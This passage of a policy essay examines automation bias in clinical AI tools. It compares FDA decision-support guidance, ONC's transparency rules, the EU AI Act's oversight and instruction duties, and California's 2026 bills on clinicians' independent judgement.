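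Other features of these experiments probably hide the bias. Participants know that someone is studying their decisions, and often suspect that some of the advice is wrong. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to assess the citations before giving a final answer, and few doctors do that for every question on a busy ward. An hour-long experiment cannot reproduce the trust that builds over months with a reliable tool. Rosbach and colleagues point out that their countdown was also artificial, because time pressure in a pathology department comes from the number of cases waiting.

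Researchers have begun to use more realistic settings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which a language model made suggestions aloud during a consultation, while the doctor was still gathering information. The study also found a signal of over-reliance. The paper notes that most earlier randomised studies of such models used fixed texts or structured tasks.

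Evidence from real care is scarcer, but it shows that the bias also occurs outside the laboratory. Electrocardiogram machines have long printed a computer's reading beside the trace of the heartbeat. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of patients whom the computer had wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Although clinicians had the trace in front of them, they accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

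## The case for showing clinicians the basis of each recommendation

A clinician can catch a wrong recommendation only if she has something to check it against. Supporters of disclosure would therefore require a tool's maker to show her what information the tool used, how it reached its answer and where it tends to fail. The radiologist reading the former smoker's scan, for example, would have reason to doubt the high score if she learned that the software had not compared the spot with earlier scans, or that the maker had tested it on very few people with scarred lungs.

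This view is attractive because a single duty would address both opacity and automation bias. Doctors could again give reasons for their decisions, and they would probably defer less to outputs they can easily check. Disclosure also lets clinicians apply knowledge that test data lack. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the pneumonia models' error about asthma, but a chest physician who saw the pattern written down would have objected at once.

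Some experimental evidence is consistent with this argument. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians rarely gave up a right answer when they thought none of the assistant's citations supported its wrong one. It is harder to say whether explanations reduce over-reliance in general, but American law has relied on the idea that they do for a decade.

### The Cures Act exemption

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. Makers can sell software outside that definition without FDA clearance or approval. The exemption has four criteria, and software must meet all of them. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, the maker must intend software that:

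1. does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline;
3. supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease; and
4. enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

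Congress gave software makers an incentive to explain their products but did not require them to. Software that lets doctors judge its recommendations for themselves can avoid regulation as a medical device, while opaque software can still be sold as a device. The implicit reasoning is that a doctor who can review a recommendation provides the check that a regulator otherwise would.

The independent-review criterion may be a weaker check in practice than on paper. It depends on what the maker intends, so as worded, software does not lose the exemption just because busy doctors follow its recommendations without reading the basis for them. A maker that considers its product exempt also does not have to file an application, so the FDA may never see the explanation. Congress did allow the Secretary of Health and Human Services to return a software function to device regulation, after notice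 and public comment, if the Secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### A guideline tool and the lung software

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software helps doctors treat end-stage kidney disease. It compares a patient's record with practice guidelines and lists the treatment options. The lung software that scored the former smoker's scan fits the exemption criteria much less well.

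| Criterion | Kidney guideline tool | Lung CT software |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met: it uses the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics in the record | Not met: it analyses a CT scan |
| Medical information | Met: it works from the record and published guidelines | Not met: its input is an image |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met: it lists options for the doctor to consider | Not met: it gives a specific diagnostic output |
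| Independent review | Met: it shows how the patient's details match the guideline | Not met: it gives a score without a basis |
| Result | Exempt | Device |

The kidney tool qualifies because the doctor can see which guideline it applies, how her patient fits the conditions for each treatment, and whether the patient's record lacked any expected information. Given enough time, she could draw up the same list by hand.

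The lung software is a device because it analyses images. The FDA expressly counts software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as a device. The product would remain one even if its maker published the training data and faithfully explained every score. The exemption therefore gives the makers of image readers, which account for most approved AI devices, no incentive to explain their outputs.

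A radiologist's written report, by contrast, counts as medical information. Software that took the words "eight-millimetre nodule" from her report and listed the follow-up options in a guideline could qualify, like the FDA's example of a tool that suggests follow-up for low bone density. The law thus regulates software that uses a doctor's interpretation of a scan less strictly than software that interprets the scan itself.

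A tool that works from a report can count as a device if its maker discloses too little. The FDA describes a tool that uses the latest mammography report to list follow-up options. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and identifies its purpose, users and patients. The FDA would still treat it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which items in the record it considered, whether the maker tested it on cases separate from those used to build it, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

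### Automation bias in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

The Cures Act does not mention automation bias. The FDA introduced the concept in guidance, which is not legally binding but sets out how the agency reads the law. In the 2022 version, the FDA used automation bias to interpret the criterion about recommendations. It reasoned that people are more likely to be uncritical of a single answer than of a list of options, and that in an emergency they have no time to look further. It therefore concluded that software failed the criterion if it gave one specific output, or a risk score for a disease, or a time-critical alert, because such software replaced the doctor's judgement instead of supporting it. The source it cited was a 2004 American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics conference paper on time-critical decision systems, not a study of doctors.

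The law firm King & Spalding objected in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the FDA had added tests that Congress never wrote. The relevant criterion in the Act requires only that software support or provide recommendations, and a single urgent recommendation meets it. This is a fair reading of the criterion, but it doesn't resolve the FDA's concern. The Act separately requires that the doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and a doctor with two minutes to act may not be able to.

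The FDA itself came to accept much of this arrangement. It was still defending its earlier positions in January 2025, when it denied a formal petition against them, but a year later it loosened some of them, as the National Law Review pointed out. In its new guidance of 6 January 2026, the FDA moved automation bias and urgency from the criterion about recommendations to the one about independent review. One statement that time-critical software failed the recommendation criterion remained, perhaps through what the National Law Review called an oversight. The FDA deleted the remaining references in the current version, issued on 29 January.

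The 2026 text still warns that urgency makes automation bias worse, but its discussion of that bias no longer includes the earlier warning about single answers. Instead, the FDA has a new policy of enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets every other criterion. Under this policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements even though the software may legally be a device.

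The FDA also changed its advice on what makers should disclose. To meet the requirement for independent review, it recommends that they state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, how to obtain those inputs and how good they must be. Makers should also describe in plain language how they developed the software, the data they used and how it performed in validation studies. With each recommendation, the doctor should see relevant facts about the patient and be told of any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. The FDA expects this information even if the software is complex or proprietary.

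In 2022 the FDA asked for a summary of the software's "logic or methods". It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, and mentions logic and methods only as something the summary could include. It advises makers to put the most useful information first and avoid overload. Shorter explanations may be more useful on a ward, since a doctor is unlikely to read a long technical manual between patients. But with the softer wording, a maker might be tempted to write little more than "machine learning". The FDA partly guards against this by requiring enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation.

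### Deregulation or clarification

FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Several lawyers interpreted them the same way. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that would let more products reach the market without FDA review. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* argues that, by giving less weight to automation bias and urgency, the FDA widened the range of software for doctors that doesn't qualify as a device.

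Other lawyers saw the revised guidance mostly as clarification. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation and notes that the agency kept many of its existing policies. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes "incremental."

For urgent software, the second group has the better argument. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid regulation as a device, so moving urgency from one criterion to another exempts nothing more. The FDA still holds that a doctor facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, remains a device. So does a tool that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist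 centre, even though it doesn't analyse the scan. Software that analyses medical images also remains a device.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that listed several options could be exempt, but software that gave a single answer could not. A maker whose software found only one suitable drug therefore had a reason to add worse options, which helped nobody. The new policy removes that reason when only one option is clinically appropriate, but the maker is usually the first to judge whether that is so. If the maker is wrong, the doctor sees no alternative that might alert her to the mistake. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA gives examples but does not define "clinically appropriate". The FDA also has not explained how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. Arnold & Porter add that the policy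 has limits, since software that predicts the risk of a time-critical event stays within the agency's focus.

The deregulation therefore covers only software that works from records and text, addresses decisions that can wait, and gives one answer. That category may still be large, since many language-model assistants could fall into it if their makers can show doctors a reviewable basis for each recommendation.

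### Instructions for use under Article 13 of the EU AI Act

In the United States, a maker can avoid device regulation by disclosing enough, whereas in the European Union disclosure is one of the requirements for regulated devices. The AI Act treats AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The lung software would normally count as high-risk.

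Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear and complete instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must cover performance in particular groups of people, requirements for input data, and relevant information about the training and testing data. They must also describe the measures for human oversight, the maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs.

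From these instructions, the radiologist's hospital could learn that the software performs poorly on scarred lungs or on scans from a certain machine, but it might not learn why one spot scored high. The Act requires providers to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", and it does not specify how interpretable an output must be. A provider could argue that a score with good instructions is interpretable enough. A hospital could reply that nobody can interpret a score of 0.8 without knowing what raised it. Courts have not had to settle this question because Article 13 does not yet apply to AI medical devices.

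Providers must give this information to the hospital, as the deployer. Unless the hospital passes it on, it may reach the purchasing department but not the radiologists. Article 13 also does not require providers to publish the instructions, so it may do little to improve the poor public documentation of CE-certified radiology products. Patients' right to an explanation has a separate legal basis.

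### Source attributes in American health records

The United States also has a direct duty to disclose, which covers the electronic health record software in which many risk scores run and ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified products support care at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

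ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised its certification criteria for decision support. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a readmission score, had to give users 31 "source attributes" describing it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who developed and funded the tool, whom it is for, its known risks, its training data, its validation results and the plans for maintaining it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. People often called the attributes a "model card" or compared them to a nutrition label.

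In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed to abolish it. ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at them. It also argued that the expected benefits had not appeared, that competitors outside the certification programme did not have to comply, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation.

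The California Department of Justice (2026) disputed these points in a letter to the federal government. Since August 2022, the state's attorney general had been asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in commercial tools. Many relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were fair, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether bias remained. The department also pointed out that federal civil rights rules require healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. A hospital can hardly do this without knowing a tool's inputs.

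Neither side had shown whether the attributes made care safer. ONC cited a lack of evidence, but the duty was less than a year old. California had good evidence that hospitals needed information, but its inquiry began more than two years before the duty took effect, so some answers may describe conditions without it. The letter also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents called AI transparency important. But the respondents were members of a group that promotes responsible AI, and people who value transparency may not use a label. California conceded that some providers struggle to use model cards to evaluate products, but argued that ONC should respond by improving the cards.

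ONC went ahead in October and issued *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5. It had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed 14, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC kept its AI proposal, however, and the rule ends both the source attributes and the duty to manage risk, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The December date comes from *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, its audit office.

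Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the attributes at the bedside, but argues that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. Some commenters on the proposal made the same point, and a large majority opposed the removal. This argument answers ONC's complaint about busy clinicians better than any claim that doctors would learn to read model cards, because a hospital committee can spend an afternoon on a tool's validation results before thousands of patients depend on it.

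ONC also answered that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the civil rights rules. But many tools inside health records fall outside FDA review, as Nonalgorithmic notes. The Cures Act excludes some of them because their makers have shown doctors the basis of their recommendations. Hospitals will have to negotiate for the rest of the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts, ask for them again with every update and monitor the tools themselves. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital may have to take what the vendor offers.

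### When the stated reason is not the real one

An explanation, such as a heat map or a language model's written rationale, can be convincing even if it has nothing to do with how the tool reached its answer. Suppose the lung software highlights a ragged edge when the type of scanner is what raised the score. The radiologist agrees that the edge is ragged and believes she has checked the software's reasoning. If she had seen only the score, she would know she hadn't checked the reasoning behind it. A disclosure duty could therefore make automation bias worse if makers met it with plausible but false explanations.

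The FDA's guidance offers limited protection against explanations that misrepresent the model. The agency says developers may sometimes need usability testing to see whether their product allows independent review. Such tests can show whether doctors understand an explanation, but not whether it accurately describes how the model works.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that a reason may be useful even if it did not produce the output. A ragged edge is evidence of cancer regardless of what raised the score, and the radiologist can see it. Similarly, a doctor can read a guideline that a language model cites without knowing how the model found it. However, a tool may offer only the evidence that favours its answer. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study usually gave up a right answer when they thought a citation supported the wrong one.

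A better reply is that much of the disclosure called for by law does not depend on a rationale. Training data, known limits and error rates are facts about how the maker built and tested the tool, and others can verify them without interpreting the network. They can also change a decision. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 spots like the former smoker's are cancers, and that the software flags 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless spots. It will flag 45 cancers and 95 harmless spots, so a flagged spot has roughly a one-in-three chance of being cancer. Then the maker discloses that in scarred lungs the software flags 30% of harmless spots. If cancer is equally common there, it will flag 45 cancers and 285 harmless spots, and the chance falls to about one in seven. For a radiologist who took the spot for an old scar, the error rate in scarred lungs is more useful than a heat map.

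A test result for scarred lungs still describes a group of patients, not this particular spot. The doctor reading the scan can use it only if the software's maker has run that test and she has time to look up the result. She may have that time with a screening scan, but a doctor who receives a sepsis alert probably does not. For such tools, the FDA does not treat disclosure as a substitute for device regulation.

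## The case for human oversight by someone able to overrule the tool

Disclosure helps only doctors who have the time and knowledge to use what the maker tells them. Supporters of human oversight say that a competent person must be able to doubt a tool's output, overrule it and stop the tool, however the tool works and however much its maker reveals.

Letting a clinician overrule the tool has practical appeal. A radiologist can notice that a spot appears unchanged on a scan from ten years ago without knowing why the software gave it a high score. She can ask a colleague, call the patient back or order another test. She is also accountable for the decision, since a licensing board can discipline her and a court can ask for her reasons.

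Automation bias can weaken oversight because it affects the person doing the overseeing. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. If a law only required a doctor to sign off each result, doctors might often sign without checking. The EU AI Act goes further by listing what the overseer must be able to do and dividing the work of making this possible between the maker and the hospital.

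### Article 14 and the five abilities

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

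Article 14(4) then sets out five abilities. The provider must supply the system in a way that gives them to the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer. The Act does not prescribe particular measures, but for the lung software the two articles might work out as follows:

| The overseer must be able to | The maker might | The hospital might |
|---|---|---|
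| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | state that the software does not detect lesions inside the airways, and show a warning when a scan differs from those in its tests | teach radiologists these limits and review a sample of results every month |
| (b) remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | warn of automation bias on the screen, or hide the score until the radiologist has recorded her own reading | cover the bias in training and allow enough time for each scan |
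| (c) interpret the output correctly | explain whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of cancer or only a high rank | check that the radiologists and the lung clinic understand the score in the same way |
| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | let her delete a mark or reject a score, and carry the change into the final report | give her the authority to do so without a superior's approval |
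| (e) intervene in its operation or stop it safely | provide an off switch that leaves the scans accessible | decide who may use the switch, and have enough staff to read without the software |

The fourth ability does not always include a choice to work without the software. Germany's screening rules, for example, do not allow that choice, though a radiologist there could still reject the score. The Act's wording leaves room for such rules because it treats disregarding an output as an alternative to not using the system.

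Stopping the lung software is simple because it only adds marks to scans, which she can read without them. Stopping software that moves urgent scans up the queue would be harder. If someone switched it off mid-shift, the scans would have to return to a sensible order, or an urgent one might end up at the bottom.

The second ability addresses automation bias by name. The Act describes it as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output, and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which include most clinical decision support. The wording fits commission errors well but omission errors less clearly, because a radiologist who overlooks a cancer that the software did not mark has relied on the absence of a mark. A regulator could reasonably treat a scan without marks as an output too, but the Act does not specify this.

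### Article 26 and the hospital's duties

Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The most important duty for oversight is in Article 26(2), which requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

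The Act does not define these four words, so their meaning depends on the task. For the lung software, competence presumably includes the ability to read a chest scan unaided, because a doctor who cannot has no reading of their own to compare with the score. This could be awkward for a hospital that bought the software to help junior doctors at night, since they are usually the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion. The hospital might need to put a senior radiologist on call, which would reduce the savings it had hoped for.

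Training would cover what this product misses and how often, as well as AI in general. Authority depends partly on hospital rules. If a radiologist needs a second signature to overrule the software but none to agree with it, she has formal authority but a strong reason not to use it. Support could mean time, access to earlier scans, or someone to call when the software behaves oddly.

Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. The Act therefore sets no limit on how many scans a radiologist may read in an hour, even though a heavy workload may leave her unable to check any of them properly.

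### Laux and Ruschemeier's critique

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that Article 14 of the Act is, as far as they know, the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is the only one the Act names, and the Act's legislative history hardly explains why. The reference was already in the European Commission's draft of April 2021. A European Parliament opinion called for safe design and trained overseers to "overcome" automation bias, but the final text asks for less.

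It requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. A radiologist can know about automation bias and still give in to it. Lyell and colleagues had told their students that some alerts were wrong, and many still followed the wrong ones. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. The wording also leaves out measures that may reduce the bias without raising awareness of it, such as a lighter workload.

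They argue for a stricter reading of Article 14. Because it requires oversight to be effective, they would not count a warning that doesn't affect the people who see it. This is sensible, but a maker could reply that legislators who wanted a reduction in automation bias would have asked for one.

Their second criticism concerns who bears the duty. Article 14 addresses the provider, which controls the software's design, screen layout and instructions. Psychological research also traces the bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, the user's training and accountability for the result, and the people around her. The hospital controls most of these. The maker of the lung software cannot know that one customer has halved its reading time per scan. Article 26 covers the hospital but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think that the "necessary" training and support should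 include measures against the bias wherever the hospital controls its causes, though they call this reading only plausible.

Breach would also be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision whether bias caused it. If the radiologist accepted a high score and the biopsy found only a scar, she may have over-relied on the software, or she may have weighed the evidence properly and been unlucky. Showing bias usually requires examining many decisions. Suppose follow-up shows that the software was wrong on 40 scans in a year and that the hospital's radiologists agreed with it on 30 of them. That would be some evidence of bias, but the scans may simply have been difficult. The case would be much stronger if other radiologists read the same 40 scans without the software and made only 10 of those 30 errors. Few claimants or regulators could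 pay for this second reading.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could review the warnings that staff received, the working conditions and the time stamps in the logs. If a radiologist repeatedly accepted scores within seconds of opening each scan, that would suggest she was not checking them. The Act's rules on documentation and record-keeping are therefore important for enforcing Article 14.

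They raise a further problem of proof, that nobody may know what an unbiased decision would have been. Their example is software that selects job applicants, where the maker's statistical test of fairness, the employer's own judgement and discrimination law may all give different answers. The problem is smaller for the lung software, since a biopsy or a later scan will often show whether the spot was cancer. But it also arises in decisions such as who should get the last intensive care bed.

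### A remedy through technical standards

Laux and Ruschemeier would address these gaps through harmonised standards, the technical documents that European standards bodies write to put the Act's general requirements into practice. If a maker follows the relevant standard, its product is presumed to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards on human oversight refer to the current state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, so that the requirements would change with the evidence, without a new vote in Parliament.

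Such a clause would require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with what causes the bias and what reduces it. The most rigorous version would require testing each oversight arrangement with its actual users. For the lung software, this might mean giving a hospital's radiologists scans with some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many of the errors they catch. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the EU or the standards bodies would impose such a costly test on every high-risk system. A cheaper version would use a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

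They prefer standards to an amendment because the Act was already in force when they wrote, while the standards bodies were still drafting. They also concede that industry may gain too much influence over standards. A duty to follow research has a weakness too, because if the studies conflict, a maker can choose those that support its existing design. A standard could limit this by naming the minimum measures for common types of tool, though the experiments on warnings and training will have to show which measures to include.

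### What can be said for the Act's approach

A duty to reduce automation bias would require a way to measure it, and researchers do not agree on one. A regulator that set a limit of 10%, for example, would first have to define what the percentage measures. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves suggest that the Act's weak wording may reflect the uncertain science.

A stronger duty could also make doctors trust good tools too little. People sometimes prefer a human's opinion to a more accurate algorithm's, a tendency called algorithm aversion. If makers had to answer only for over-reliance, they might protect themselves by designing tools that cast doubt on every output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that even the present duty may encourage such designs. In the earlier worked example, clinicians who ignored the tool would avoid 24 new errors but lose 108 corrections. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest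 that the EU may have accepted some extra human error to keep decisions in human hands. In medicine, those errors would harm patients, many of whom might prefer the more accurate result.

The awareness duty also covers only one of the five abilities. A radiologist who knows that the software does badly on scarred lungs, understands its score and can reject it with one click is better protected than she would be by a warning alone. Together, the five abilities cover much of what a maker can do. The criticism about hospitals is harder to answer, because a radiologist with too many scans to read will not use these abilities even if the maker supplies all five.

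Under EU data protection law, a decision can count as automated even when a human formally has the last word. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, on credit scoring, the Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision because the lender's final decision depended decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still have made an automated decision in this sense.

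### When the duties begin

Neither article yet binds the makers of AI medical devices or the hospitals that use them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, kept devices within the high-risk rules but postponed those rules by a year, to August 2028. Its stated reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. The main dates are now:

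| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The general duty on AI literacy began to apply |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law are due |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission measures that may limit overlapping duties are due |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients |
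| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The literacy duty is therefore the only one of these that hospitals must already meet, and the 2026 amendment weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the amended text, they must take measures to support the development of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could probably comply by offering a good course, even if some of its radiologists never finished it.

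Many products may also remain exempt after the 2028 date. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system whose type and model was already on the market by then, unless its design later changes significantly. The maker can keep selling new copies, so a lung tool on sale today could stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years. Software makers update their products often, so many will eventually lose this exemption. But a maker that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would help radiologists catch errors. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have until August 2030 to comply.

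The measures due in August 2027 could narrow the maker's duties further. The amendment lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including those in Article 14, where product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Device law already requires makers to reduce errors in use and to consider the training of intended users, so some makers will probably argue that it already gives equal protection. They may find this hard to show for automation bias, which device law does not mention. The hospital's duties would remain, because Article 26 is not among the articles the Commission can limit.

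### The proposal to govern devices mainly through device law

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change in COM(2025) 1023, a revision of the EU's medical device rules intended to make them simpler and less burdensome. The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the product laws that the Act works alongside. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, but for products in Section B, equivalent requirements must come through the product law itself.

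The argument for the move is that makers already face heavy requirements under device law. A second set adds paperwork and cost, which burden small companies most, and may delay tools that would help patients. A single law would also give each maker one set of rules to interpret. The EU accepted similar reasoning for machinery, which the 2026 amendment moved to Section B because the two sets of rules might overlap.

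Opponents can cite the same amendment's preamble in reply. It describes the AI Act as complementing product law without duplicating it, because the Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. It also notes that makers can already build the AI checks into their existing risk and quality management systems. On this view, better guidance would remove most of the duplication.

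For human oversight, the more serious objection to moving devices to Section B is that hospitals could lose their duty under the Act to choose competent overseers and support them. That duty is in Article 26, which does not apply to Section B products. When the EU moved machinery, it told the Commission to carry over the design requirements, including Article 14, and some of the provider's other duties, but not the deployer's. If devices followed the same model, makers would still have to design for oversight, but the Act would lose the part that comes closest to addressing the causes of automation bias inside hospitals. Device law deals mainly with manufacturers and could not easily fill the gap, though legislators could write an equivalent of Article 26 into it.

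The proposal has not become law. When Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in July 2026, they changed how it applies to machinery but not to medical devices. They could still reach a different result in the separate negotiations on device law. Meanwhile, device makers have to prepare for August 2028 without knowing whether the high-risk rules will then apply to them directly.

### California's split decision

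California's legislature considered what a clinician needs in order to use her authority to disagree, which Article 26 does not specify. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on clinicians' judgement and vetoed two others.

The bill he signed, AB 1979, was stricter at first. The April draft, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), required health facilities to ensure that they based no clinical decision solely on the output of a decision support system. It also required licensed professionals to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving decisions based on such output. Farouk (2026), the California Hospital Association's lobbyist, urged legislators in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* to vote against the bill unless they amended it. He argued that AI tools help clinicians, for example by detecting cancer earlier and reducing burnout.

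By July the central duty had changed, and facilities had to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* describes the signed law in the same terms and lists the association as neutral after the amendments. The difference resembles the one between awareness and reduction in the AI Act. The April draft would have barred a hospital from sending the former smoker for a biopsy on the score alone. The signed law requires the hospital to take reasonable steps to leave the radiologist free to reach her own view, so it may still comply if she accepts the score without rereading the scan.

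AB 1979 also contains a firmer rule. According to the Medical Board of California's analysis of the July version, facilities may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The analysis also quotes the bill's author, Assembly Member Mia Bonta, who cites a 2023 study as evidence that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". In that study, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had support from a systematically biased model. This is good evidence for her point, which also applies to her own bill because the bill relies mainly on the clinician's judgement.

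The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), as amended in June, would have addressed the pressure on that judgement by barring employers from retaliating against workers in direct patient care solely because they had overridden a tool's output or relied on it. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. Staff could also have asked for a list of the tools in use and a summary of each one's purpose, known limits, training data and validation. In lawsuits, a company or hospital could not have escaped liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the tool broke the chain of causation, although it could still have presented evidence about the clinician's share of the fault. The union National Nurses United (2026) supported the bill, arguing that it would stop developers and hospitals from scapegoating health workers.

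Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) summarises the veto message. Newsom objected that the retaliation rule would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. He did not discuss the part about lawsuits, so his view of it is unknown.

His objection has some force. If a hospital disciplined a nurse who had dismissed a sepsis alert, she would call it retaliation and the hospital would call it a response to poor care. The Commissioner could hardly decide between them without judging whether a competent nurse would have dismissed the alert. But the legislature could have sent that question to the nursing board and left the employment dispute with the Commissioner. Without such a rule, a clinician in California has a right to independent judgement, but these laws give her no specific protection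 if her employer punishes her for using it. The AI Act's requirement of "authority" may protect European clinicians a little more, since a hospital that disciplines a radiologist for a reasonable override has arguably not given her the authority to overrule the tool.

SB 903, a bill on mental health care, would have banned companies from advertising chatbots for use as psychotherapy, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026). It also set out when a professional had to take part. An AI could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but interpreting the result would have required professional judgement, according to Nonalgorithmic. Newsom considered the restrictions too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening determinations, and invited legislators to try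 again.

Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had backed nine AI bills that year and won seven. Both bills that failed would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the governor's decisions overall but said there was still work to do on human oversight in health care.

The problem raised in the objection to SB 903 applies to every oversight rule. A professional who must approve each routine result has less time for the difficult ones, and after hundreds of correct results she may approve the next without reading it. It may be better for her to review only the doubtful cases and let the tool handle the rest, but only if someone has tested how often the tool is wrong about which cases are routine.

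## The case for approving tools on tested performance

Some scholars would judge clinical AI mainly by tests of this kind, without requiring anyone to understand how it works. Medicine already uses treatments whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, so they prescribed it for decades before anyone could explain its effect. On this view, the law should require the same evidence for a diagnostic tool as for a drug, showing whether it works, for which patients and for how long.

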